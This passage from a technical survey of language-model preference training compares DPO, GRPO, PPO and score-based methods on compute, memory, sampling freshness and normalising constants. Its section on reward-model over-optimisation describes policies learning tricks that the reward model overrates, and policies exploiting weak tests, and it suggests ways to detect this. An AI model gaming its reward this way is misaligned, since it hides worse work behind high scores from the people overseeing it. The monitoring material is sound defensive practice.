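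The method scored highest on all three models, but its 0.6-point lead over IcePop on the smallest depends on setting the constant to 2.3. Other positive values gave scores between 32.5 and 34.1, all below IcePop. It is safer to conclude that some correction usually works better than none, and that a bad correction can ruin a run. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the average score to 8.9, and raising very small ratios as well as capping large ones reduced it to 6.0.

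### Over-optimising the reward model

A stable run can still make the model worse, because the policy may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Xu and colleagues cite cases where the policy produced wrong or needlessly complicated text.

A small calculation shows why the damage comes late. Suppose the reference model writes ordinary responses, with a true quality of 0, and good ones, with a true quality of 1, and the reward model scores both correctly. A third kind, one response in 10,000, contains a trick that earns a score of 2 although its true quality is −1. The table gives the ideal policy for several values of β.

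| β | Ordinary | Good | Trick | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 83% | 12% | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

The score and the true quality are almost identical for β values down to 0.5, and someone watching the score would see no reason to stop. When β is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1, the score nearly doubles and the quality collapses. A single run with a low β goes through broadly similar stages as the policy moves away from the reference model, with the same rise and fall seen in DPO.

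The score used for training can't show when the policy's responses start getting worse, so a team needs a separate evaluation that isn't used in the updates. The evaluator can be people, a stronger language model or a separate reward model, which Xu and colleagues used for their dialogue models. Once the evaluation scores start to fall, the team can stop training, raise β, or collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Even when a program checks the answers, a policy can exploit weak tests.

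However, a policy doesn't necessarily inherit its judge's flaws. The judge in the Norwegian run wrote poor Norwegian, yet native speakers preferred the trained policy's fluency to that of a model fine-tuned on machine-translated responses in 67.5% of comparisons. The judge graded qualities such as correctness and safety without targeting fluency, and the only Norwegian the policy trained on during this stage was its own. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the policy kept the fluency it had learned in pretraining.

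### Warning signs

Before the first update, the trainer should recompute the log-probabilities of the first batch and compare them with the sampler's. The trainer and sampler have the same weights at that point, so any difference comes from numerical error or a bug. Later in an asynchronous run, the sampler's weights lag behind the trainer's, which adds to the difference and makes it hard to tell how much comes from each source.

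| Quantity to log | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups in which all rollouts score alike | Rises steadily | Prompts have become too easy or are too hard |
| KL divergence between sampler and trainer | Climbs or jumps | Rounding, expert routing or stale weights |
| Largest token ratios, and share of tokens clipped | Both grow | Too many steps per batch, stale rollouts or a high learning rate |
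| Error of the value network | No better than always predicting the average reward | Value network undertrained |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises while the reward stays flat | β too low, or the wrong KL estimator or placement |
| Training reward and an independent judge's score | Reward rises while the judge's score falls | Over-optimisation |
| Response length, separately for successes and failures | Failures get longer | Loss averages over each response's own length |

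Someone should also read the highest-scoring rollouts at every checkpoint. If the policy has learned to exploit errors in the reward model, the exploit will show up there first.

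## The cost and benefit of fresh samples

Generating new responses throughout training adds a moderate amount of computation but can add a lot of time. In experiments where both kinds of training learn from the same labels, fresh samples usually improve the model, and they can be several updates old without losing much of their benefit.

### Counting operations

A model with N parameters does about 2N operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, 2N for the forward pass and 4N to compute the gradient. The table gives the number of operations per prompt, in units of NT, for responses of T tokens. In the table, online DPO samples eight responses and trains on the best and worst.

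| Step | Stored DPO pair | Online DPO, 8 sampled | GRPO, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the responses | – | 16 | 16 |
| Score them with a reward model | – | 16 | 16 |
| Run the reference model | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Recompute the sampling probabilities | – | – | 16 |
| Train the policy | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 16 | 48 | 112 |

A GRPO group takes seven times as much compute as a stored pair but provides four times as many responses to train on, so the compute per response is only 1.75 times as high. PPO adds 64NT for eight rollouts if its value network is as large as the policy.

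These figures are for a reward model the same size as the policy and one training pass per response. They leave out the prompts and the part of attention whose compute per token grows with length. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that part adds less than 2% at 1,000 tokens but about 50% at 30,000. Many trainers also save memory by repeating the forward pass during the gradient computation, which raises the total to 20NT for a stored pair and 128NT for a GRPO group.

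For an 8-billion-parameter model, 60,000 prompts and 1,000-token responses, training on stored pairs takes about 5 GPU-hours and GRPO takes about 37. This assumes that a GPU does 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

Mathematics runs can take less compute because a checking program replaces the reward model. A run without a KL penalty also doesn't need the reference model, and with one update per batch, the trainer can skip recomputing the sampling probabilities. That leaves generation and training, which together take 64NT per group.

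Creating a stored pair by generating two responses and scoring them with a reward model takes another 8NT, which brings the total for the pair to 24NT. If the pair is the best and worst of eight responses, creating it takes 32NT and the total is 48NT, the same as online DPO. But stored pairs can be reused, so a sweep over five values of β takes 96NT per prompt, compared with 240NT for five online runs.

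When people supply the labels, labelling may cost more than training. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on 30% of a dialogue dataset's human labels and had it label the rest. They then weighted each pair's DPO loss by the small model's confidence. The resulting policy beat one trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Their smallest annotator has 125 million parameters, so using it to label a pair adds only about 2% to the computation in a DPO update of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The results come from single runs scored by a reward model, so the saving is better established than the improvement in quality.

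### Why generation is slow

Training can process all the tokens of a response at once because the text already exists. Generation produces them one at a time, and the GPU must read every weight from memory for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up 16 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, although the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds. A 1,000-token response takes about 4.8 seconds to generate. Training on it needs three times as many operations but only about 0.12 seconds of GPU time.

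Batching narrows the gap, because one reading of the weights can serve many responses. In this example, with about 300 responses in progress, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the GPU also has to keep and reread a cache of intermediate results for every response. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 KB per token. 300 responses of 1,000 tokens therefore need 39 GB of cache, which takes more than twice as long to read as the weights. At 4,000 tokens per response, the caches would need 157 GB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB card.

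Uneven response lengths waste more time. Suppose 63 responses in a batch of 64 finish after 1,000 tokens and one runs to 8,000. The batch takes about 40 seconds, and for roughly 35 of those seconds the GPU is generating a single response. A good sampler fills the empty slots with new prompts, but a trainer that needs the whole batch still has to wait for the last response.

### Models in memory

A model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter with the usual Adam optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen model needs only 2. The table applies these figures to networks of 8 billion parameters and assumes the sampler keeps its own copy of the policy.

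| Method | In training | Frozen, including the sampler's copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program and no KL penalty | Policy | Sampler | 144 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model, sampler | 176 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model, sampler | 304 GB |

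PPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO, almost entirely because of the value network. These totals exclude the sampler's caches and the intermediate results of training. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that online DPO needs less memory than GRPO in the training step because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a whole group.

### Measured times

Liu and colleagues timed GRPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four H100s. Their online version took over 12 times as long as their offline version, which used stored pairs. Both trained on two responses per prompt, but the online version sampled and scored eight. For a reward model about the size of the policy, the number of operations implies a slowdown of only about 3.5 times. Slow generation probably accounts for much of the difference, and generation and training ran one after the other.

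The gap can be much smaller. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports training times for a 2.8-billion-parameter model on short dialogues. Offline DPO took 0.92 hours. Iterative DPO, which generated new responses three times during the run, took 2.67 hours, or 2.9 times as long. This is close to the ratio of 3 in the table of operations. Zhang, Zhou and Cai generated responses to a third of the prompts at a time, and such large batches use the hardware efficiently.

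Asynchronous sampling saves time by generating the next batch while the trainer works on the last one. Suppose 8 GPUs take 60 seconds to generate a batch and 32 others take 20 seconds to train on it. Each cycle lasts 80 seconds if the two groups take turns, but 60 if they work at the same time. Moving nine GPUs from training to generation would make both stages take about 28 seconds, provided the work divides evenly.

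However, 40 GPUs that all generate and then all train would also take 28 seconds under the same assumption. Asynchronous sampling removes idle time, including the wait for the last long response, but doesn't reduce the work. It also makes the rollouts slightly stale, which can make training unstable.

Refreshing the sampler less often has a similar benefit. If the sampler gets new weights every 10 updates, it can generate the responses for all 10 in parallel, so long responses delay training once instead of 10 times. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models but report no timings. Liu and colleagues also leave open how much full overlap would save.

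### Iterative and online DPO

An online DPO run has five steps.

1. Train a reward model on stored comparisons, or use an existing reward model or a checking program.
2. Copy the current policy to the sampler and have it write several responses to each prompt in a new batch.
3. Score the responses and make a pair from the best and worst. Skip prompts whose responses score nearly the same.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss for s updates.
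5. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

With s = 1 this is fully online DPO, and with s between about 5 and 100 it is usually called semi-online. Iterative DPO normally means a few long rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. The "online" runs of Liu and colleagues also work in rounds, each with 1,024 prompts and about 32 updates. Liu and colleagues discard a prompt if its best and worst scores differ by less than 0.01, which removes about 18% of the pairs.

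Another choice is whether to reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round. If it is reset, the KL penalty limits the change within each round but not the total change. In the ideal case, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises, so n rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/n. In the earlier example with three responses, one round at β = 0.5 raises the probability of the best response from 0.05 to 0.52, and a second round raises it to 0.91.

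Lanchantin and colleagues had to reset the reference model in their mathematics runs to keep training stable. When they kept it fixed, responses could suddenly become extremely short, and accuracy fell. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, so the policy could improve its reward at first by writing less. For general instructions, they kept the reference model fixed without this problem. DPO training also sometimes diverged suddenly. Raising Adam's epsilon, a small constant that limits the optimiser's steps when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

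### Fresh samples with the same labels

A reward model trained on stored pairs adds no human judgements to those that offline DPO already uses, so it is not obvious that sampling new responses and scoring them with that model should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

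An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from those labels. In the online runs, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the same labels and then labelled pairs of responses that the current policy wrote. To evaluate each policy, the 11-billion-parameter model compared its responses with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

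At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with wide margins for summarisation and helpful dialogue and smaller ones for harmless dialogue and general chat. Tang and colleagues swept the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs but used a single setting online, so better tuning can't explain the online advantage. However, they matched the runs by divergence rather than computation, and the online runs used more computation.

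Online training may do better because its data is more varied. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the results were little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a chat dataset, the results came close to those of the online run.

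The shuffled runs used the same responses and labels as the online run, so most of the benefit depended on when the policy saw each pair. This makes sense if a pair is most useful while the policy is likely to write similar responses. A pair from the end of the run contains text the starting model rarely produces, and a pair from the beginning corrects mistakes a later policy no longer makes.

Tang and colleagues also trained an offline policy on higher-quality responses. They took pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and had the large preference model label them. The resulting policy improved only slightly on the starting model, but offline training did improve when the responses came from a model close to the starting policy. This suggests building an offline dataset by sampling from the model to be trained, even if a stronger model is available.

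As in the scaling-law experiments with DPO, accuracy on stored pairs predicted response quality poorly. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they ranked about half or fewer of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for offline policies. Online training still did better with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't compare pairs, although Tang and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time.

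### How often to refresh the samples

Training does not have to be perfectly on-policy. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the online data slightly left performance unchanged, though more extensive shuffling reduced it.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of the refresh interval directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers, and separately on 1,000 user prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. The starting model wrote the offline pairs, so training on them involved no mismatch with another model's writing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests and scores on two instruction benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

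| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

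On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one. The online and semi-online runs differed on Math500 by no more than about one and a half standard errors. On general instructions, training with an interval of 100 was too unstable at the settings used. An interval of 10 was nearly as good as fully online training on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard, so it seems safer to refresh more often when a reward model does the scoring.

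Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only 24% on AlpacaEval. In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online DPO runs also updated their reference model and the offline run didn't, so fresh samples may not explain the whole gap on Math500. The general-instruction experiments don't have this problem because all the DPO runs kept the same reference model.

GRPO and online DPO performed about equally overall, with online DPO better on AlpacaEval and GRPO better on Arena-Hard. If both sample eight responses, online DPO needs fewer than half as many operations per prompt, but the time saving is proportionally smaller because generation takes equally long. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response, and combining that loss with GRPO's, but neither change made a substantial difference.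 Increasing GRPO's group size from 4 to 8 raised its Math500 score from 55.7 to 58.1, but groups of 12 scored 57.6 despite using 50% more responses per prompt than groups of 8.

Fresh samples don't compensate for a reward that covers the wrong tasks. Online DPO on general prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on general and maths prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500, about as good as specialised training, and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, slightly better than specialised training. The policy also learned to write longer responses because the reward model scored them higher, so the researchers had to correct for length when choosing checkpoints.

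### Getting more from stored data

Liu and colleagues argue that the source of the responses is incidental, and that a modified loss can get most of the benefit of fresh samples from stored data. They start from prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles, in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They propose that training should weight responses by how probable they seem to people, and show that PPO's clipping is a special case of this weighting.

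The "humanline" version of a loss replaces the reference model every k steps with the policy from just before the latest update. It also limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 before computing the loss. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell lists the length-corrected win rate first, then the uncorrected one.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
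|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
| KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
| GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |

After correction for length, the humanline versions match online training. The uncorrected scores are less favourable, especially for KTO, where nearly all of the gap with online training remains. The humanline KTO model wrote shorter responses, so the conclusion depends on how well the correction works. The online GRPO runs used only two responses per prompt in the loss, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't use the method to its full potential.

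Updating the reference model takes time, so offline humanline GRPO took nearly twice as long as plain offline GRPO. It was still more than six times as fast as the online version.

On mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and generated 64 steps' worth of responses at a time. Plain GRPO performed significantly worse under this schedule, while the humanline version solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as online GRPO. The schedule didn't change the total number of responses, but it allowed larger batches and made it easier to overlap generation with training. The model collapsed when they updated the reference at every step, and needed an interval of 12 to 24 steps between updates.

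Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which may have a simpler explanation than human perception. In DPO, a reference model only one step old keeps the log-ratios close to zero, so the weight on each pair stays near 0.5 instead of shrinking as the policy learns. The policy can then move much further from its starting point. The experiments support the recipe but don't settle which explanation is right.

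The recipe also needs suitable data. Liu and colleagues got significantly worse results when they trained on the quarter of responses with the lowest average log-probability per token under the reference model (below −0.36). A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with humanline DPO scored 67.5 when the training responses came from a smaller Gemma model, but 56.3 when they came from Llama. With online DPO it scored 66.5. Since DPO computes the reference log-probabilities anyway, a team can use them to check its stored responses before training.

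### The reward model as a rival explanation

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO samples new responses and uses a separate reward model to judge them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, accounts for much of iterative DPO's advantage. They compared a reward model with a DPO policy, starting from the same model and using the same data. The reward model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones than those implied by the DPO policy. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

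The reward model may learn more reliably because it adds only one small output layer, while DPO represents rewards through probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the DPO policy could memorise the labels but the reward model couldn't.

DP3O lets offline DPO use a reward model without generating new responses. It trains the reward model on the stored pairs, then replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the model's predicted probability. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being preferred. A loss that uses only that prediction is lowest when the implicit reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The earlier correction for wrong labels also gives the gap a finite target, but DP3O sets a different target for each pair.

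A larger reward model supplied the true preferences in the main experiment. Each win rate below is the average of the win rates against the starting model's responses and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

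Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. DP3O does save this time, but it closes only about half of the gap to iterative DPO in win rate and a third of the gap in reward. The first round of iterative DPO, which already used the reward model, had a win rate of 41.2%, and only the third round beat offline DPO. This comparison between rounds is weak evidence, though, because each round used only a third of the prompts.

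The other studies are harder to reconcile with the claim that the reward model is the main cause. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, a separate preference model had labelled all the data, but offline training still fell behind on three datasets. Lanchantin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used one reward model to score both offline and online responses in their instruction-following experiments, and the online runs did much better. Lanchantin and colleagues also found a gap on mathematics, where a program checked the answers. A separate reward model helps when the alternative is learning directly from noisy labels, but it can't explain the gaps in these experiments.

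DP3O's advantage is clearest when the labels are unreliable. With 30% of the labels flipped, its average win rate was 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for offline DPO. With 45% flipped, DP3O and offline DPO fell to 39.9% and 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%. Iterative training treats the reward model's choices as correct in every round, so a bad reward model makes the policy steadily worse. A team should therefore test its reward model on held-out comparisons before generating fresh samples.

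## Learning from scores without online sampling

A reward model gives every response a score, and a test suite gives every program a pass rate, but DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair. Suppose three programs for the same task pass 95%, 90% and 10% of the tests. At the start of training, DPO gives the 95% and 90% pair the same loss and weight as the 95% and 10% pair, although the first two programs are nearly equal in quality. Policy gradient methods use scores directly, but they normally generate new responses throughout training. Several methods are designed to learn from scores on stored data, and each has to deal with the normalising constant Z(x).

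### Why a single score needs the constant

The formula for the best policy gives every response a target for its implicit reward, which is its score minus β log Z(x). One can train the policy towards these targets by minimising a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The best policy makes this loss zero on every response, so the responses can come from any source, including a fixed dataset.

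In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, β log Z(x) was 0.83. This is the score at which a response should keep its reference probability.

Without the constant, the targets would equal the scores, 0, 1 and 2. No response would have to lose probability, and the three probabilities would have to add up to 5.28. With a real dataset, the policy could get closer to such targets by raising the probability of every stored response with a positive score, good or bad, and taking that probability from text outside the dataset. If the constant is too high, training lowers the probability of nearly all the stored responses.

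### Cancelling the constant

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, cancel the constant by subtracting one response's equation from another's. For two scored responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right)^2$$

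If two responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and β is 0.1, their log-ratios should differ by 5, whereas plain DPO sets no limit on the difference.

In its original form, REBEL works in rounds, each using the current policy as the reference model. For each prompt, the policy generates one response, and a second comes from either the policy or a fixed dataset. REBEL is also close to policy gradient training. Applying one step of Gauss-Newton, a standard method for least-squares problems, to its regression gives the natural policy gradient. This older algorithm measures the size of an update by how much the policy's probabilities change. In the paper's experiments, REBEL outperformed PPO, DPO, REINFORCE and RLOO on summarisation.

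However, REBEL uses only the difference between two responses' scores, not how good each response is. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same update as 0.9 and 0.8. The loss also stays the same if both responses become less likely by the same factor, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

The same cancellation works for larger groups. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, give each response an adjusted reward R, which is its score minus its implicit reward. Under the best policy, all responses to a prompt have the same R. For m responses, their loss is

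$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(R_i/\beta)\right) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

which is zero only if the adjusted rewards are all equal. Before training, with two correct responses out of eight and β at 0.1, the loss is 0.86 − 0.25 = 0.61.

They trained on a fixed pool of responses to mathematics problems and compared their method with GRPO and with AGRO, which minimises the variance of the same adjusted rewards. Their method had the highest accuracy on MATH-500 at every checkpoint from 160 updates onwards. GRPO also used stored responses in this test, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with online training. In their main setting, which generates new responses, the method depended heavily on updating the reference model. The average score over five benchmarks was 46.6 when they updated the reference model regularly and 33.0 when they kept it fixed.

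### Learning the constant

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) keeps the loss for single responses and trains a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x). Richemond, Tang and colleagues designed it for datasets with one scored response per prompt (*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, 2024). Each step draws a batch of stored responses and updates both the policy and V to reduce the squared error.

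With only one response per prompt, V could in principle reduce the loss to zero by memorising the scores. For example, if a response has a score of 0.9 and V(x) is also 0.9, the loss is zero with no change to the policy. DRO therefore relies on V learning the typical score for similar prompts. By default, DRO uses separate networks for the policy and V. If they are the same size, V takes up as much training memory as PPO's value network. Matrenok and colleagues argue that training the two together loses the simplicity and stability of DPO, but they didn't test DRO, which had no open implementation.

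FlowRL, a method for mathematics and programming, also learns the constant. It comes from the literature on generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Its loss is the square of

$$\log \frac{Z_\phi(x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

where Z_φ is the learned constant. Multiplying this expression by β gives DRO's error with the sign reversed, so the two methods minimise the same quantity up to a fixed factor. FlowRL trains on fresh rollouts, however.

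Kim and colleagues build on FlowRL, using a learned constant that approximates each prompt's current pass rate. At every step, they train on the prompts with predicted pass rates closest to 50%. They also store recent correct responses and reuse those from prompts where the prediction was furthest off. On AIME mathematics competitions, this raised the average first-attempt pass rate by up to 29.1% over GRPO and 40.0% over FlowRL. The method still needs several new rollouts per prompt, so its savings come from using samples better.

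### Estimating the constant from samples

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduce A*-PO, which estimates the constant before training. The reference model writes eight responses to each mathematics problem, and a program marks them as right or wrong. The estimate is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) over these responses. At each training step, the policy writes one new response per problem, instead of a group, and trains on the squared error. A*-PO is therefore still an online method.

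If two of the eight responses are correct, a very large β gives an estimate of 0.25, the average score. The estimate rises to 0.48 at β = 0.5 and 0.86 at β = 0.1, and approaches 1, the best score, as β falls towards zero.

Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 for the estimate but 0.001 in the training loss. For a pass rate of 25%, the exact constant at β = 0.001 is 0.999, so the practical algorithm optimises for something other than the best policy in the formula. A correct response gets a target of 0.52, which would require a log-ratio of about 520. That is impossible unless the reference model gives the response a log-probability below −520. While log-ratios stay small, the term with β = 0.001 has little effect, and the loss behaves much like REINFORCE with a baseline computed in advance.

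Training a 7-billion-parameter model with A*-PO took 11.0 hours, including the initial sampling, compared with 20.2 for GRPO and 20.5 for PPO. It scored 76.2 on MATH500, against 73.2 for GRPO and 74.4 for PPO. With smaller models, A*-PO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other. GRPO used only two responses per prompt, which provide a reward signal only when one is right and the other wrong, and that happens at most half the time. Using more responses per prompt would have improved GRPO's results but slowed its training.

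*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter et al., 2026) applies the same loss to rollouts from an older version of the policy. This version is also the reference model, so each group of rollouts provides its own estimate of the constant. According to Zhang and Zhang, the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used a similar squared loss and repeatedly updated the reference.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, avoid online sampling altogether. They train on stored responses with the supervised loss and weight each response by exp(r/β)/Z(x). Their estimate of the constant for prompt x_i uses the B responses in the current batch:

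$$\hat Z(x_i) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\big(r(x_i,y_j)/\beta\big)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)$$

The paper first describes the y_j as samples from the reference model. If they are, the formula counts the reference probability twice, because likely responses already appear more often in the sample. In the example with three responses and β = 0.5, the estimate would average 1.09, although Z is 5.28. The paper then assumes that the responses are spread uniformly over all possible text. In that case the reference probability belongs in the formula, but the result should be multiplied by the number of possible responses.

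Neither assumption holds in the algorithm itself, because most of the y_j are answers to other prompts in the batch. The reference model would almost never give those answers to prompt x_i, so the term for the prompt's own response normally dominates the sum. Dividing by the estimate then cancels exp(r/β), and the weight is about B/π_ref(y_i | x_i), whatever the score. For a response with a log-probability of −200 and a batch of eight, the weight would be 8 × exp(200). No training run could use such weights, so the working code presumably differs from the printed formula.

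The experiments also suggest that the estimate matters little. The average benchmark score was 67.5 with batches of two, 68.4 with batches of eight, and 68.3 when the reference model wrote eight responses to each prompt for the estimate. Du and colleagues report that their method roughly matched GRPO in about a quarter of the time or less. But in the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO scored only 60.3, while ordinary DPO after supervised fine-tuning scored 69.0 on the same tests, so the GRPO run was probably far from its best.

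### Replacing scores with ranks

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by changing the reward so that the constant is known. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces a response's score with its rank, which is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them gets a reward of 0.9.

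If the reference model's scores are spread continuously, with no ties, their ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. Ten per cent of responses rank in the bottom tenth, another ten per cent in the next tenth, and so on, whatever the shape of the original scores. The constant is then a simple integral that is the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \int_0^1 \exp(q/\beta)\, dq = \beta\big(\exp(1/\beta) - 1\big)$$

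At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77. The loss for one response with rank q is

$$\left(q - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a stored program passes 80% of its tests. Before training, the reference model writes 20 programs for the same task, and 18 of them pass 80% of the tests or fewer, so the stored program's rank is 0.90. Its target is 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13. At the start of training the log-ratio is 0 and the loss is 0.13², or about 0.017. The gradient raises the program's probability until its log-ratio reaches 1.30, which makes the program 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model. If the log-ratio rises to 2, the error becomes −0.07 and the gradient lowers the program's probability.

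| Rank | Target at β = 0.1 | Probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 1/15 |
| 0 | −0.77 | 1/2,203 |

Each response therefore has its own finite target, and training doesn't need a second response to compare it with. The reference model's 20 programs are only used to compute the rank, so the training code can save their scores and discard the text.

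### Errors in the rank

QRPO knows Z exactly but has to estimate the rank. With n reference scores, the standard error of a rank q is

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$$

For a rank of 0.9 estimated from 20 scores, the standard error is 0.067, about half the target of 0.13. With a single reference score, the estimated rank can only be 0 or 1. But the estimate is right on average, and training with a squared loss fits the average, so errors on different prompts partly cancel.

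Errors in a sampled Z don't cancel in this way, because at a low β nearly every estimate is too low, as in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards. Matrenok and colleagues also conclude that ranks are much less noisy, but they seem to overstate the difference because they apply their large-sample formula for the noise in Z to only ten samples.

A low β makes errors in the estimated rank more serious. At β = 0.003, training should raise a response's probability only if its rank is above 0.983. With three reference scores, the estimated rank exceeds 0.983 only if the response matches or beats all three. A response with a true rank of 0.9 does so 73% of the time, and training then raises its probability even though its true target is negative.

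### A different optimum

Ranks also change which policy is best, because they ignore the size of the gaps between scores. In the example with responses A, B and C, the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the ranks are 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the original rewards writes C more than 99.9% of the time. With ranks as rewards, it writes A 15% of the time, B 64% and C 21%. Raising C's original reward from 2 to 200 would make no difference. (With only three possible scores, the ranks aren't uniform, and Z is about 5,209 instead of 2,203.)

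For continuous scores, the optimal QRPO policy resembles sampling N responses from the reference model and keeping the highest-scoring one, with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, the policy's responses have an average rank of 0.90, and the best of 11 samples has an average rank of 0.92. This may be enough for a team whose reward model gives unreliable scores at the top of its range. To give the rewards a different distribution, a team can apply another function to the rank and compute the new normalising constant as an integral.

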